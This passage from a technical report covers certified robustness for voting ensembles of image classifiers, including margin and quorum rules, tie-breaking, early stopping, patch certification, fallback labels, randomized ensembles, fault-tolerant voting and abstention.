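| y1, y1, y1, a1, a1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| y1, y1, a1, b1, c1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y1, y1, a1, b1, c0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, only two of five members vote for y, but the other three can never combine their votes against it. In the fifth row, the only member voting for c is uncertified and may switch to a or b, which would produce a tie at two votes.

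The margin rule certifies everything that the majority rule certifies. If C_y is above one half, all the other weight totals less than one half, so C_y > U + C_j for every rival j. The margin rule certifies more only if at least two rival labels have certified votes (derived here). If all the certified votes against y are for one label j, then C_y + U + C_j = 1, so C_y > U + C_j means the same as C_y > 1/2. The two rules are therefore identical for two-class problems. With equal weights, the smallest ensemble for which they differ has four members, which return y1, y1, a1 and b1.

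On a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10, the margin rule could certify a label with two votes out of eleven if the other nine members each certified a different rival label. Members accurate enough to be worth combining will rarely certify even three different labels for the same image, so the gain over the majority rule is probably small in practice.

Weights make more difference, because a member with more than half the total weight always determines the ensemble's label and certificate. Weighted voting therefore includes using a single model as a special case. But the weights must not depend on the input. Suppose a member gets two votes when it has a certificate and one when it doesn't. If A returns ("cat", 1) and B returns ("dog", 0) at x, "cat" wins by two votes to one, and the margin rule certifies it because 2 > 1. At x′, A may return ("cat", 0) and B ("dog", 1), and "dog" then wins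 by two votes to one. The certificate at x is false because the label again depends on the members' certificates.

### No better certificate for the same vote

Apart from ties, no query-access rule that returns the same label can certify more inputs than the margin rule. The argument, derived here, shows that the worst case in the soundness proof can occur.

Suppose the margin rule returns 0 because C_y < U + C_j for some rival j. Consider an x′ at which every uncertified member returns (j, 0) and every certified member keeps its label. The earlier table of possible answers includes all of these changes, so some set of sound members makes them together. At x′, y has weight C_y and j has weight U + C_j, so the ensemble no longer returns y, and a certificate of 1 at x would be false for these members.

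A query-access rule receives the same answers at x from other members whose labels never change inside the ball, so it must return 0 for them too.

This result applies to only one way of choosing the label. An ensemble that always returns the first member's label can certify the answers ("dog", 1), ("cat", 0), ("cat", 0), which an equal vote cannot, but it returns "dog" where the vote returns "cat". The result therefore shows only that the certificate for a given vote can't be improved except in ties, not that voting gives the best certified accuracy.

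### Ties

Mangal and colleagues break ties in favour of the label with the lowest index in a fixed numbering of the classes. Their certificate never relies on this, because it requires C_y > U + C_j, which keeps y strictly ahead throughout the ball. If C_y equals U + C_j, the worst case at x′ is a tie between y and j, which y wins if it comes before j in the order. The ensemble can therefore safely certify a few more inputs with a rule derived here, which requires C_y > U + C_j for each rival j that comes before y and C_y ≥ U + C_j for each rival that comes after. No looser rule would be safe, since a tie that y loses is a real counterexample for some set of sound members. In the last row of the table above, the rule certifies y if y comes before both a and b.

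The same adjustment appears in a defence against attacks on training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train each member on a separate part of the training set, so that an attacker who adds or removes one training example affects at most one vote. If label c has n_c votes, it keeps winning after up to

⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + 1[c′ < c]))/2⌋

such changes, where the maximum runs over all rival labels c′, the term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ comes before c in the order, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The division by two is there because one altered vote can both leave c and join c′. For example, with ten votes against six, two altered votes lead to a tie at eight. The label c therefore withstands two changes if it comes first in the order, but only one if its rival does.

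The tie-break order has to be the same everywhere in the ball. If the ensemble broke ties at random, it could return two different labels for the same photograph, and no certificate based on winning a tie would hold. The tie-break also must not depend on the members' certificates. Suppose A returns ("cat", 1) and B returns ("dog", 1) at x. Neither label can change within the ball, so an alphabetical tie-break always returns "cat", and a certificate of 1 is sound. If the ensemble instead favored the label with more certified votes and used alphabetical order only when those were equal, it would still return "cat" at x. But at some x′ in the ball, A may have lost its certificate while B has kept its own, and the ensemble would return "dog".

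### Stopping the count early

A voting ensemble need not run every member on every input. In an ordinary vote without certificates, the count can stop once the leading label has more votes than the runner-up would have if all the remaining members voted for it (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *EMS*).

For a certified ensemble, the condition also has to settle the certificate. Let R be the total weight of the members that have not yet run. The worst that such a member can do to y's certificate is to return certificate 0 or certify the strongest rival, and in both cases it adds its weight to the right-hand side of the margin rule. The ensemble can therefore stop and return (y, 1) as soon as

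C_y > U + C_j + R for every rival j.

This condition, derived here, is the margin rule with the remaining members treated as uncertified. With five equal members, three answers of ("dog", 1) are enough to stop, because 3 > 2. If the third answer were ("dog", 0), the label would be settled but the certificate would still depend on the last two members. If the label is settled and C_y + R ≤ U + C_j for some rival j, the certificate will be 0 whatever the remaining members answer, so the ensemble can stop and return (y, 0). If the label isn't settled, the remaining members can skip their certifiers once at least half of the total weight is uncertified, because no label can then earn a certificate.

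This kind of early stopping doesn't affect soundness, because it gives the same answer as the full vote at every input. The order of the members can differ between inputs, so the program can start with those most likely to agree. Liu and colleagues do this with nine language models that answer test questions. They rank the models by how often each agreed with the final answer on similar earlier questions, run the first five at once, and add others one at a time until the result is settled. On average, this method used 5.84 of the nine models and 44% fewer tokens than a full vote.

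Accuracy matched the full vote on four of the five benchmarks, but on the fifth, MMLU, it was 90.50%, against 90.37% for the full vote. An exact stopping rule should produce no difference. Ties are a likely explanation, because the stopping condition doesn't cover them and a tie may go to a different answer when the order of the models changes.

Other methods save more computation by accepting that the early answer will sometimes differ from the full vote. *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (Kalman, 2026) uses linear programming to find the stopping strategy that runs the fewest models for a permitted rate of disagreement. This suits ordinary classification, but a low rate of disagreement doesn't preserve a certificate, because an attacker can look for a point in the ball where the early answer differs from the full vote.

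*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2021) uses a shortcut called K-consensus aggregation. The method orders the members by their accuracy on noisy images and runs the first K. If these all predict the same class, it averages their scores and returns the result. Otherwise it runs the remaining members and averages all the scores. With K = 2 and ten members, the first two can therefore return a class that the full ensemble would not have chosen.

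The certificate of the full vote doesn't carry over to this rule. An example derived here shows this for a version that counts votes instead of averaging scores. Let K be 2, and let five members return, in order, ("cat", 1), ("dog", 0), ("dog", 1), ("dog", 1) and ("dog", 1). The first two disagree, so all five run and "dog" wins four to one. The margin rule gives this result certificate 1 because 3 > 1 + 1. At some x′, the second member may return "cat". The first two members then agree, so the count stops and the ensemble returns "cat".

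A sound certificate must follow the shortcut's steps. If the first two members both certify "dog", they agree on it throughout the ball, and the ensemble can return ("dog", 1) without running the other three. Two certified votes out of five are enough because the same two members always run first. If the first two certify different labels, they disagree throughout the ball, and the margin rule for all five members applies.

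Horváth and colleagues combine members that have no certificates and certify a smoothed version of the whole ensemble instead. They use the ensemble, including the shortcut, as the base classifier for randomized smoothing, which requires only the labels that the ensemble returns under noise. The certificate is therefore as valid as that of any other smoothed classifier, although smoothing the full ensemble without the shortcut might have produced a different classifier.

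The table gives the savings from the shortcut alone on CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.25. The average radius is the certified 2-norm radius averaged over the test images.

| Ensemble | K | Average radius | Speed-up | Inputs for which only K members ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 larger networks | 1 | 0.546 | 10.0× | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.576 | 3.25× | 85.8% |
| | 5 | 0.583 | 1.59× | 74.2% |
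| | 10 (full) | 0.583 | 1× | 0% |
| 50 smaller networks | 1 | 0.528 | 50.0× | 100% |
| | 2 | 0.544 | 6.50× | 87.7% |
| | 10 | 0.551 | 2.01× | 69.8% |
| | 50 (full) | 0.551 | 1× | 0% |

With K = 2, the ten-network ensemble keeps 81% of its gain in average radius over a single network, with less than a third of the full ensemble's computation. Exact counting could reduce computation by a factor of at most 1.67, because a vote among ten equally weighted members is never settled before the sixth answer. The paper's larger figure, a 55-fold reduction in the number of noisy samples, comes from combining the shortcut with a method that stops sampling early on easy images.

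### Votes over masked copies of one image

The margin rule also works when the votes come from masked copies of one image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such votes in CostCert, a method for certifying images against patches. Each copy shows only a vertical strip of the image, 19 pixels wide in the experiments. A single network labels every copy, and each label counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the strips.

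For any one patch position, the copies that the patch doesn't touch will vote as before, like certified members. The others may vote for anything, like uncertified members. Write a_y for the number of untouched copies that vote for y, and Δ for the largest number of copies that a patch can touch. The label y is sure to stay in first place if

a_y > Δ + a_j for every rival j and every patch position,

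which is the margin rule with Δ in place of U. Some older methods require a lead of more than 2Δ in the original vote instead. This treats every touched copy as a vote that y loses and its rival gains, even if many of those copies had voted for other labels.

In the paper's worked example, nine of 17 copies vote for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can touch at most three copies, and at one position all three vote for "panda". That leaves six untouched votes for "panda" and four for each of the other labels. Since 6 is less than 3 + 4, first place can't be certified. An attacker could change all three votes to "dog", which would then beat "panda" by seven votes to six.

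CostCert assumes that the true label loses every tie, because the tie-breaking rule may be unknown when the certificate is computed. The inequality is therefore strict, and the certificate holds under any tie-breaking rule, but it misses some cases that could be certified if the rule were known to favour the true label. The published algorithm takes the true label as an input, so as written it measures certified accuracy on labelled test images. To certify a new image, one would apply the same inequality to the label that the vote returns.

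CostCert is mainly meant to certify that the true label stays among the top k labels, such as the first five suggestions in a shopping app. In the panda example with k = 2, an attacker can push "panda" to third place only by raising both "dog" and "cat" from four votes to six. That requires altering four votes, but the attacker can alter only three, so "panda" stays in the top two. Earlier methods compared "panda" with each rival separately and counted all three altered votes towards each one. They therefore allowed for "dog" and "cat" both reaching seven votes, which would require six altered votes.

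Zhou and colleagues measured the difference in certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the same network and the same masked copies for both calculations.

| Patch area | First place, separate comparisons | First place, CostCert | Top five, separate comparisons | Top five, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.1% | 46.1% | 58.5% | 69.6% |
| 2% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 52.1% | 66.4% |
| 3% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 47.2% | 64.0% |

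The two calculations agree exactly for first place. An attacker needs only one rival to overtake the true label and can use every available vote on that rival, so comparing rivals one at a time overstates nothing. For the same reason, the margin rule for ensembles can compare each rival with the true label separately.

A certificate can cover cases that the margin rule cannot if it uses more than the members' answers. Suppose three members all return "dog" without a certificate, because a patch could change each member's label. The patch would have to be in the top left corner to change the first member's label, in the centre to change the second's, and in the bottom right corner to change the third's. No single patch can change two of the labels, so "dog" always keeps at least two votes. A query-access rule must still return 0, since it receives only three uncertified votes.

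MajorCert, the method in Zhou and colleagues' 2023 paper, can certify such an image. Each of its three members takes a vote over masked copies of the image, which show rows, columns or square blocks. If the majority rule returns 0, the program works out which labels each member could return for each patch position, and checks whether every combination of these labels gives the same winner.

On CIFAR-10, with patches of 2 × 2 pixels, MajorCert reached 71.1% certified and 88.1% clean accuracy, compared with 69.6% and 86.6% for the underlying method with one kind of mask. With 5 × 5 patches, MajorCert's certified accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 57.1% for the underlying method. These results combine the majority rule with the check of all combinations, so the gain from the check alone is at most the gain from both.

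## What can be returned when too few members agree, and why does soundness not depend on it?

Five members may return "cat", "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship" for the same photograph. No label has a majority, so the majority rule gives certificate 0, but the ensemble still has to return a label. An ordinary vote returns "cat". In an appendix, Mangal and colleagues describe a rule that picks a label at random in such cases, and they prove that it is sound. The proof works because the ball around a certified input contains no input at which the ensemble picks a random label. A random label can change between two queries with the same photograph, but this only happens outside those balls.

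### Three outcomes

The rule applies to an odd number N of members and has three outcomes:

1. If enough members return the same label y, each with certificate 1, the ensemble returns (y, 1). These members form a certified quorum.
2. If there is no certified quorum but enough members return the same label y, whatever their certificates, the ensemble returns (y, 0). These members form a label quorum.
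3. If there is no label quorum either, the ensemble returns a random label with certificate 0. The label returned in this case is the fallback label.

In a footnote, Mangal and colleagues suggest that the ensemble can instead return the plurality label, the label with the most votes, to help clean accuracy. They note that this doesn't change the theorems.

The "permutation-based cascading ensembler" is a voting rule. A quorum exists if at least one ordering of the members puts enough agreeing ones at the front, so no member has priority over another.

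The definition of a quorum numbers the positions in an order from 0 to N − 1 and requires a position j, with (N + 1)/2 ≤ j ≤ N − 1, whose member agrees with every member before it. Positions 0 to j hold j + 1 members, so the smallest quorum has (N + 3)/2 members, one more than a majority.

| Members | Majority | Smallest quorum as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 |

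With three members, all three have to agree. With one member, no position satisfies the condition, and the ensemble always returns a random label.

This is probably a slip, because the condition would give an exact majority if the positions ran from 1 to N, and the appendix presents the rule as another form of the equal vote. For the answers ("cat", 1), ("cat", 1) and ("dog", 0), an equal vote returns ("cat", 1), but the printed rule returns a random label with certificate 0. Replacing (N + 1)/2 with (N − 1)/2 in both conditions fixes this. The soundness proof works for either quorum size because it only needs each quorum to contain more than half the members.

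Even with this correction, the two rules differ slightly. If two members certify "cat" and three others certify "dog", "truck" and "ship", the margin rule certifies "cat", but there is no quorum under the permutation-based rule, which returns a random label. With a plurality fallback, the permutation-based rule becomes the majority rule.

### Why a certified input never leads to the fallback

In the proof below, a certified quorum needs c of the N members and a label quorum needs q, where c and q may differ. Suppose the ensemble returns (y, 1) at x, and let x′ be any input in the ball around x.

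1. As in the proof of the majority rule, the c or more members that return (y, 1) at x all return y at x′.
2. Since c ≥ q, the label y has a label quorum at x′.
3. Since q > N/2, no other label has a label quorum at x′. No other label has a certified quorum there either, because that would take at least as many members.
4. The ensemble therefore returns y at x′, with certificate 1 or 0, and doesn't reach the fallback.

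The proof doesn't depend on how the ensemble chooses the fallback label. The label could be random or always the same, come from a network that isn't a member, or depend on the members' certificates.

The label in the second outcome cannot be chosen freely, by an argument derived here. Suppose a majority of members return "cat" at x′ without certificates, while the most accurate member returns "dog". Returning "dog" can make the ensemble unsound, even with a certificate of 0, because for some sets of sound members the same majority certifies "cat" at an input x within ε of x′. The ensemble then returns ("cat", 1) at x, so it must also return "cat" at x′. If no label has a majority at x′, no majority can certify a label at any input within ε of x′, because those members would all return that label at x′ too. With quorums of an exact majority, the ensemble can therefore choose its label freely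 only where no label has a majority.

The proof uses four premises about the rule, besides the soundness of the members. The examples in the table show that each premise matters.

| Premise | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The fallback label has certificate 0 | Three uncertified members return "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the ensemble returns ("cat", 1). Nearby, the first member switches to "dog", which then has a majority. |
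| The count for a label quorum ignores certificates | Three members certify "cat". Nearby, all three still return "cat" but have no certificates, so the ensemble counts no votes and uses the fallback. |
| A label quorum is more than half of the members | With four members and quorums of two, two members certify "cat" at x and the other two certify "dog" at x′. |
| A certified quorum is at least as large as a label quorum | A label can have enough certified votes at x but too few votes of any kind at x′. |

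The last row is the easiest mistake to make. Take nine members, with five certified votes needed for a certificate and six votes for a label quorum. At x, five members return ("cat", 1), one returns ("cat", 0) and three return ("dog", 0), so the ensemble returns ("cat", 1). At some x′ in the ball, the uncertified "cat" voter may switch to "dog", and one of the five certified members may lose its certificate. "Cat" then has five votes, four of them certified. That is too few for either quorum, so the ensemble uses the fallback. (If a certificate also requires a label quorum, the uncertified voter's switch is enough by itself.)

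With ten classes, a random fallback returns a label other than "cat" nine times out of ten, which makes the certificate at x false. The certificate holds with a plurality fallback, which returns "cat" because it still has five of the nine votes. More generally, an ensemble with a plurality fallback returns the label with the most votes at every input. The size of the label quorum therefore doesn't affect which label is returned, and soundness only requires certified quorums of more than half the members.

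These thresholds could easily end up in a real program. For nine members, the exact majority is five and the printed quorum is six. The appendix states the conditions for the two quorums separately, so a programmer who corrected only the condition for certified quorums would get this combination. The footnote is right that the choice of fallback doesn't matter for the rule as defined, but the plurality label is safer because it also protects against this kind of error.

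The cascade returns its last member's label when no member certifies, which violates the premise that a label quorum counts votes without regard to certificates. Suppose two members certify "cat" and the last member returns ("dog", 0). If the first two still predict "cat" at some x′ in the ball but without certificates, the permutation-based rule counts two votes for "cat" and returns ("cat", 0), but the cascade returns "dog".

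### What the fallback label costs

The fallback affects only clean accuracy. Suppose an ensemble sorts 100 test inputs into ten classes. A certified quorum forms on 60 inputs, and its label is right for 58 of them. Only a label quorum forms on another 25, and its label is right for 20. No quorum forms on the remaining 15. The ensemble therefore has 78 right answers before it uses any fallback.

| Fallback label | Right on the 15 inputs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
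|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 on average | 79.5% | 58% |
| Always the same class | 1.5, if the classes are equally common | 79.5% | 58% |
| Plurality | 7 | 85% | 58% |
| A designated accurate member | 9 | 87% | 58% |

The nine right answers in the last row are made up, like the other figures, and a different member might do worse than the plurality label. Whatever the fallback, clean accuracy lies between 78% and 93%, and certified accuracy stays at 58%. A random label is useful here only to show that the proof doesn't depend on the fallback.

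Whether to return the plurality label or a designated member's label depends partly on the number of members. With three members, no majority means three different labels with one vote each, so the tie-break determines the plurality label. If the tie-break picks the class with the lowest number, the result is hardly better than a fixed class. A designated member is the obvious choice here. With five members, votes without a majority can split 2–1–1–1, 2–2–1 or 1–1–1–1–1, and only the first has a clear winner. A sensible compromise is to return the plurality label where there is one and use the most accurate member to choose among tied labels. Certificates never depend on the fallback, so this tie-break can use any available information, including certificates.

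The designated member should be the one that is most accurate on inputs without a quorum, which may not be the most accurate overall. Held-out labelled images can show which member that is, if enough of them lack a quorum. In ensembles like the MNIST cascades of Wong and colleagues, the best member is far more accurate than an equal vote, so it is probably the better fallback too. But as a fallback, it can't correct a wrong label that has a majority.

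In a two-class problem with an odd number of members, one label always has a majority, so the ensemble never needs a fallback. But with the quorum size as printed, an ensemble of three members that split two to one would return a random label, which is wrong half the time no matter how accurate the members are.

### Picking a random member for every query

A random fallback applies only where no quorum forms, whereas a randomized ensemble picks one member at random for every query and returns that member's label. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) defines such an ensemble by giving each member a fixed probability of being picked, independent of the input. Randomized ensembles are appealing because they save compute by running only one member per query.

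The members' certificates don't carry over to an ensemble that picks a member at random for each query. Suppose it picks A or B with equal probability, and A returns ("cat", 1) while B returns ("dog", 1). If the ensemble passes on the chosen member's certificate, the unaltered photograph may get ("cat", 1) on one query and ("dog", 1) on the next. The ensemble's certificate is sound only if every member it might pick returns (y, 1). A majority isn't enough (derived here), because a single uncertified member may return a different label at x′ whenever the ensemble picks it. If the members that return (y, 1) have a total probability of 0.9, the ensemble can give the weaker guarantee that it returns y with probability at least 0.9 on each query anywhere in the ball. An attacker who can try again will still eventually get another label if the remaining member returns one.

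Most work on randomized ensembles measures robustness with attacks and provides no certificates. Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that for any deterministic classifier there is a more robust randomized one. They trained pairs of networks in sequence, the first with standard adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples made for the first. The pairs' expected accuracy under attack seemed to be about 15 percentage points higher than a single network's.

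Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the attack behind this result was unsuitable. It was a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image step by step in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest, while staying inside the ball. For a randomized ensemble, the attack used the members' average loss, but the direction that raises this average may be a poor one for fooling any individual member.

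For example, this happens with two linear classifiers that both label the point (0, 0) correctly. The first changes its label when x₁ falls below −1, and the second when x₂ falls below −1. The attacker can move the point by up to 1.2. Moving it straight left fools the first classifier and straight down fools the second, so either move cuts the expected accuracy from 100% to 50%. But an attack that follows the steepest rise in average loss moves the point diagonally to about (−0.85, −0.85), which fools neither classifier, so the measured accuracy stays at 100%.

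Their attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it looks for a change that, added to those already made, would fool that member, and it keeps the change only if expected accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for two-class linear classifiers that all classify x correctly. For neural networks, ARC approximates each member by a linear classifier near the current image and repeats the process, but this version has no such guarantee.

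The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255, for pairs trained by Pinot and colleagues' method.

| Network | Single network, PGD | Randomized pair, average-loss attack | Randomized pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
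| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every pair does worse than the single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same in the 2-norm and on three other image collections, including ImageNet. The columns compare different attacks, so the table alone doesn't prove that the pairs are less robust. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of picking the first network, and under ARC the ensemble was always most robust when that probability was 1, which means it was no longer random.

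A simple calculation shows that the average-loss figures are inflated. The single network in the table is also the first member of the pair, and the ensemble picks it about 90% of the time. In the ResNet-20 case, an attacker who ignores the second member and uses the ordinary PGD attack on the first reduces the first member's accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the second member classified every image correctly, the pair's expected accuracy would be at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or about 51%, but the average-loss attack gave 61.10%. The average-loss figure exceeds this limit in every row of the table, by this report's own calculation.

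The ResNet-20 pair had higher accuracy when the average-loss attack was tried from ten random starting points (62.95%) than when it was run once. This was another warning sign, because more attempts should make an attack stronger.

Dbouk and Shanbhag ended their 2022 paper by calling for randomized ensembles with provable guarantees. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for such ensembles to be useful, and gives a way to find the best sampling probabilities and a new training algorithm. The 2022 results show that the usual attacks can't be trusted to test randomized ensembles, but they don't rule out these ensembles in general.

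Some later evaluations have the same weakness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack left one simple randomized ensemble with 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper treats this as a failure of the attack, since the members hide the gradients that AutoAttack needs. When AutoAttack detects a randomized defence, it only prints a warning, which is easy to miss. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, doesn't accept randomized models.

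*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) nevertheless relies partly on AutoAttack for its claim of robustness. An ensemble without random selection was vulnerable to AutoAttack and to Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, while one with random selection resisted both. This could be real robustness, but the same pattern would appear if random selection only confused the attacks. Research on the idea continues, for instance in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026).

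### The same problem in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers had to decide what to return when there is no majority long before neural networks had certificates. Aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants use redundant computers or independently written programs, and a voter combines their outputs. With three modules, a common arrangement, the voter can hide one faulty result. If all three results differ, it needs some other output.

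*A taxonomy for software voting algorithms used in safety-critical systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Bass and Bennett, 2004) surveys more than 70 publications on such voters. *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett) distinguishes agreement-based voters, such as majority voters, which produce a result only if enough modules agree, from voters that always produce one, for example by averaging the inputs or taking the middle value.

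When a majority voter finds no agreement, it can output a default value that moves the system towards a safe state or a stop. Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei call this a benign result in *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (2005). They define reliability as the share of outputs that are correct and safety as the share that are correct or benign, so a benign result lowers reliability but not safety. In the invented example with 100 inputs, a plurality fallback gives 85 right and 15 wrong labels, so reliability and safety are both 85%. Returning a default value on the 15 inputs without a quorum would give 78% reliability and 93% safety.

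Experiments show the same trade-off. Bass, Latif-Shabgahi and Bennett (1997), in *Experimental comparison of voting algorithms in cases of disagreement*, injected several errors at once into a simulated system with three modules and compared seven voters. The median voter, which always produces a result, gave the most correct outputs but also the most catastrophic ones. Majority and plurality voters gave the fewest catastrophic outputs.

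The rule most similar to the permutation-based rule is "consensus majority voting", which McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) proposed in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*. It also has three cases: the voter returns the majority result if there is one, otherwise the most common result, and if there is a tie, it picks one of the tied results at random. Their example has eleven programs and three possible outputs. If five programs give the correct output and the others split three and three, a majority voter reports a failure, although the most common output is correct. If the split is five, five and one, a random choice between the two leading outputs is right half the time. McAllister and colleagues prefer the random choice to reporting a failure only if a wrong answer is no worse for the system than no answer.

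In one simulation, five programs with four possible outputs were each correct between 35.7% and 81.9% of the time. A majority vote was correct 73.5% of the time, less often than the best single program. Consensus voting raised this to 85.1%.

Consensus voting's gain over majority voting comes from cases in which exactly two of the five programs are right. If errors are equally likely to produce each of the three wrong outputs, the three mistaken programs all give different outputs in 6 of 27 cases, and the correct output wins. In 18 cases, two of them agree and tie with the correct output, which wins half of these ties. In the other 3, all three agree and form a wrong majority. Consensus voting is therefore right in 15 of 27 cases, or 56%, while majority voting is right in none (derived here). If only one program is right, at least two of the four mistaken programs must agree, so the correct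 output can neither win nor tie.

This calculation probably overstates how well the plurality fallback works for image classifiers. It assumes that errors are independent and evenly spread, but several networks may well mistake the same blurred cat for a dog. McAllister and colleagues recognized this problem in software, where the number of possible outputs is effectively smaller if programs tend to fail in the same way. Still, *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* compared voting methods on twenty independently written programs and found consensus voting usually preferable.

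When the modules of a control system disagree, the voter can also estimate the missing result from earlier outputs. *Voting Algorithms in Multiple Error Scenarios for Real-Time Control Applications* (Latif-Shabgahi, Bennett and Bass, 2002) introduced such voters, called predictor voters. This approach makes sense for a sensor reading that changes little from one moment to the next. An ensemble that classifies video could likewise use the previous frame's label as its fallback. Its certificates would remain sound, because the fallback label would still have certificate 0 and would appear only where no majority forms.

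When too few members agree, an ensemble can return its best guess with certificate 0 and let the receiving system decide whether to use it. An ordinary voter has no certificate, so its guess looks like a normal result. If the receiving system ignores the certificate, the ensemble's guess is as risky as a voter's, and a default output or abstention may be better.

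## What changes when the ensemble may abstain?

An ensemble abstains by returning no label, written ⊥, instead of its best guess with certificate 0. The guess carries more information, because a system can treat ("dog", 0) as ⊥ but cannot recover "dog" from ⊥. Abstention is still useful because people and programs may ignore certificates. If the ensemble replaces every uncertified label with ⊥, all the remaining labels can carry the same guarantee, which requires certificates of only half the usual radius.

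### The strict and the relaxed guarantee

Under the strict guarantee, every point in the perturbation ball around a certified input receives the same label as that input. This is the same soundness condition as before, with an abstention (⊥) counted as a change of label. For example, if x receives ("cat", 1) and some x′ in the ball around x receives ⊥, the certificate at x is false.

The relaxed guarantee lets a label disappear but not turn into another label. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call this property global robustness. A classifier F has it if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε,

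F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥.

An attacker who starts from a photograph labelled "cat" may be able to make the ensemble abstain, but cannot make it answer "dog". If the ensemble returns ⊥ on a photograph, the ball around that photograph may contain some points labelled "cat" and others labelled "dog", since two points in the ball can be up to 2ε apart. Even a useless classifier that always abstains satisfies the relaxed guarantee.

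Leino and colleagues build abstention into the network by giving ⊥ a score of its own. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how fast the score of class i can change with the input, and let r be the radius that the network has to certify. If class j has the highest score, the score of ⊥ is the largest value of

(score of i) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r

over all rival classes i. This assumes that the leading score falls and the rival's rises as fast as the bounds allow. For example, let "cat" score 1.30 and "dog" 1.00, with both bounds equal to 1 and r = 36/255, or about 0.141. If "dog" is the strongest rival, ⊥ scores 1.00 + 2 × 0.141 = 1.28, and the network returns "cat". If "dog" scored 1.05, ⊥ would score 1.33 and win.

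### Why half the radius is enough

Leino and colleagues prove that a network that abstains unless it can certify its label at radius ε/2 satisfies the relaxed guarantee at radius ε. The same is true of an ensemble that returns y if more than half of its members return (y, 1), and otherwise abstains. This rule is "certified quorum or abstain". The proof for ensembles, derived here, assumes members with sound certificates at radius ε/2:

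1. Suppose the ensemble returns "cat" at x₁ and "dog" at x₂, and the two inputs are at most ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 is then within ε/2 of both.
2. More than half of the members certify "cat" at x₁, so all of these return "cat" at m.
3. More than half certify "dog" at x₂, so all of these return "dog" at m.
4. Two majorities share at least one member, which would have to return both labels at m. That is impossible.

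The program doesn't need to run anything at m, and the members may have no certificates there. The margin rule can replace the majority rule, because if it were sound at x₁ and x₂, both "cat" and "dog" would win the vote at m.

A radius smaller than ε/2 would not be enough, as an example with ε = 1 and a single member shows. The member classifies points on the number line, switching from "cat" to "dog" at 0, and has a perfect certifier. With certificates at radius 0.5, it returns "cat" below −0.5 and "dog" from 0.5 upwards, and abstains in between, so points with different labels are always more than 1 apart. If the radius is 0.4 instead, it returns "cat" at −0.45 and "dog" at 0.45, which are only 0.9 apart.

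The argument also works for some attacks that aren't norm balls, provided a midpoint exists (derived here). If two images differ only inside a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, a midpoint m can take the left 16 columns of the patch from the first image and the right 16 from the second. Then m differs from each image only inside a patch 16 pixels wide and 32 high, so certificates against patches of that size are enough. An attack that replaces one word of a text has no midpoint, because the replacement can't be split into two smaller changes, so the members need certificates for the full change.

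Requiring certificates at only half the radius can substantially increase the share of images with correct labels covered by a guarantee. Under the strict guarantee at a 2-norm radius of 72/255, the larger LipNeXt model of Hu and colleagues can certify correct labels for 68.6% of test images. If it abstains wherever it has no certificate at 36/255, it labels 81.7% correctly, and the relaxed guarantee at 72/255 covers all of those labels.

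### Which rules satisfy the relaxed guarantee?

A cascade can still fail when each member without a certificate returns ⊥ instead of a label that might be wrong. At x, the first member may abstain and the second return "cat", so the cascade returns "cat". At x′, the first member may return "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". The cascade then gives x and x′ different labels, even though each member satisfies the relaxed guarantee.

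Larger certificates don't help. For any certificate radius r, the earlier pair of members on the number line still fails if the second member switches at 2r, because the cascade returns "cat" just below r and "dog" at r.

The table applies the relaxed guarantee to this cascade and four other rules. The counterexamples are derived here.

| Rule | Satisfies the relaxed guarantee? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
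| Return the first member's label that isn't ⊥ | No | A member earlier in the order may gain a certificate for another label. |
| Return a certified label if no member certifies another, otherwise ⊥ | No | The two members above give "cat" just below r and "dog" at r. |
| Return the majority label whatever its certificates, otherwise ⊥ | No | All members may return "cat" without certificates at x and "dog" at x′. |
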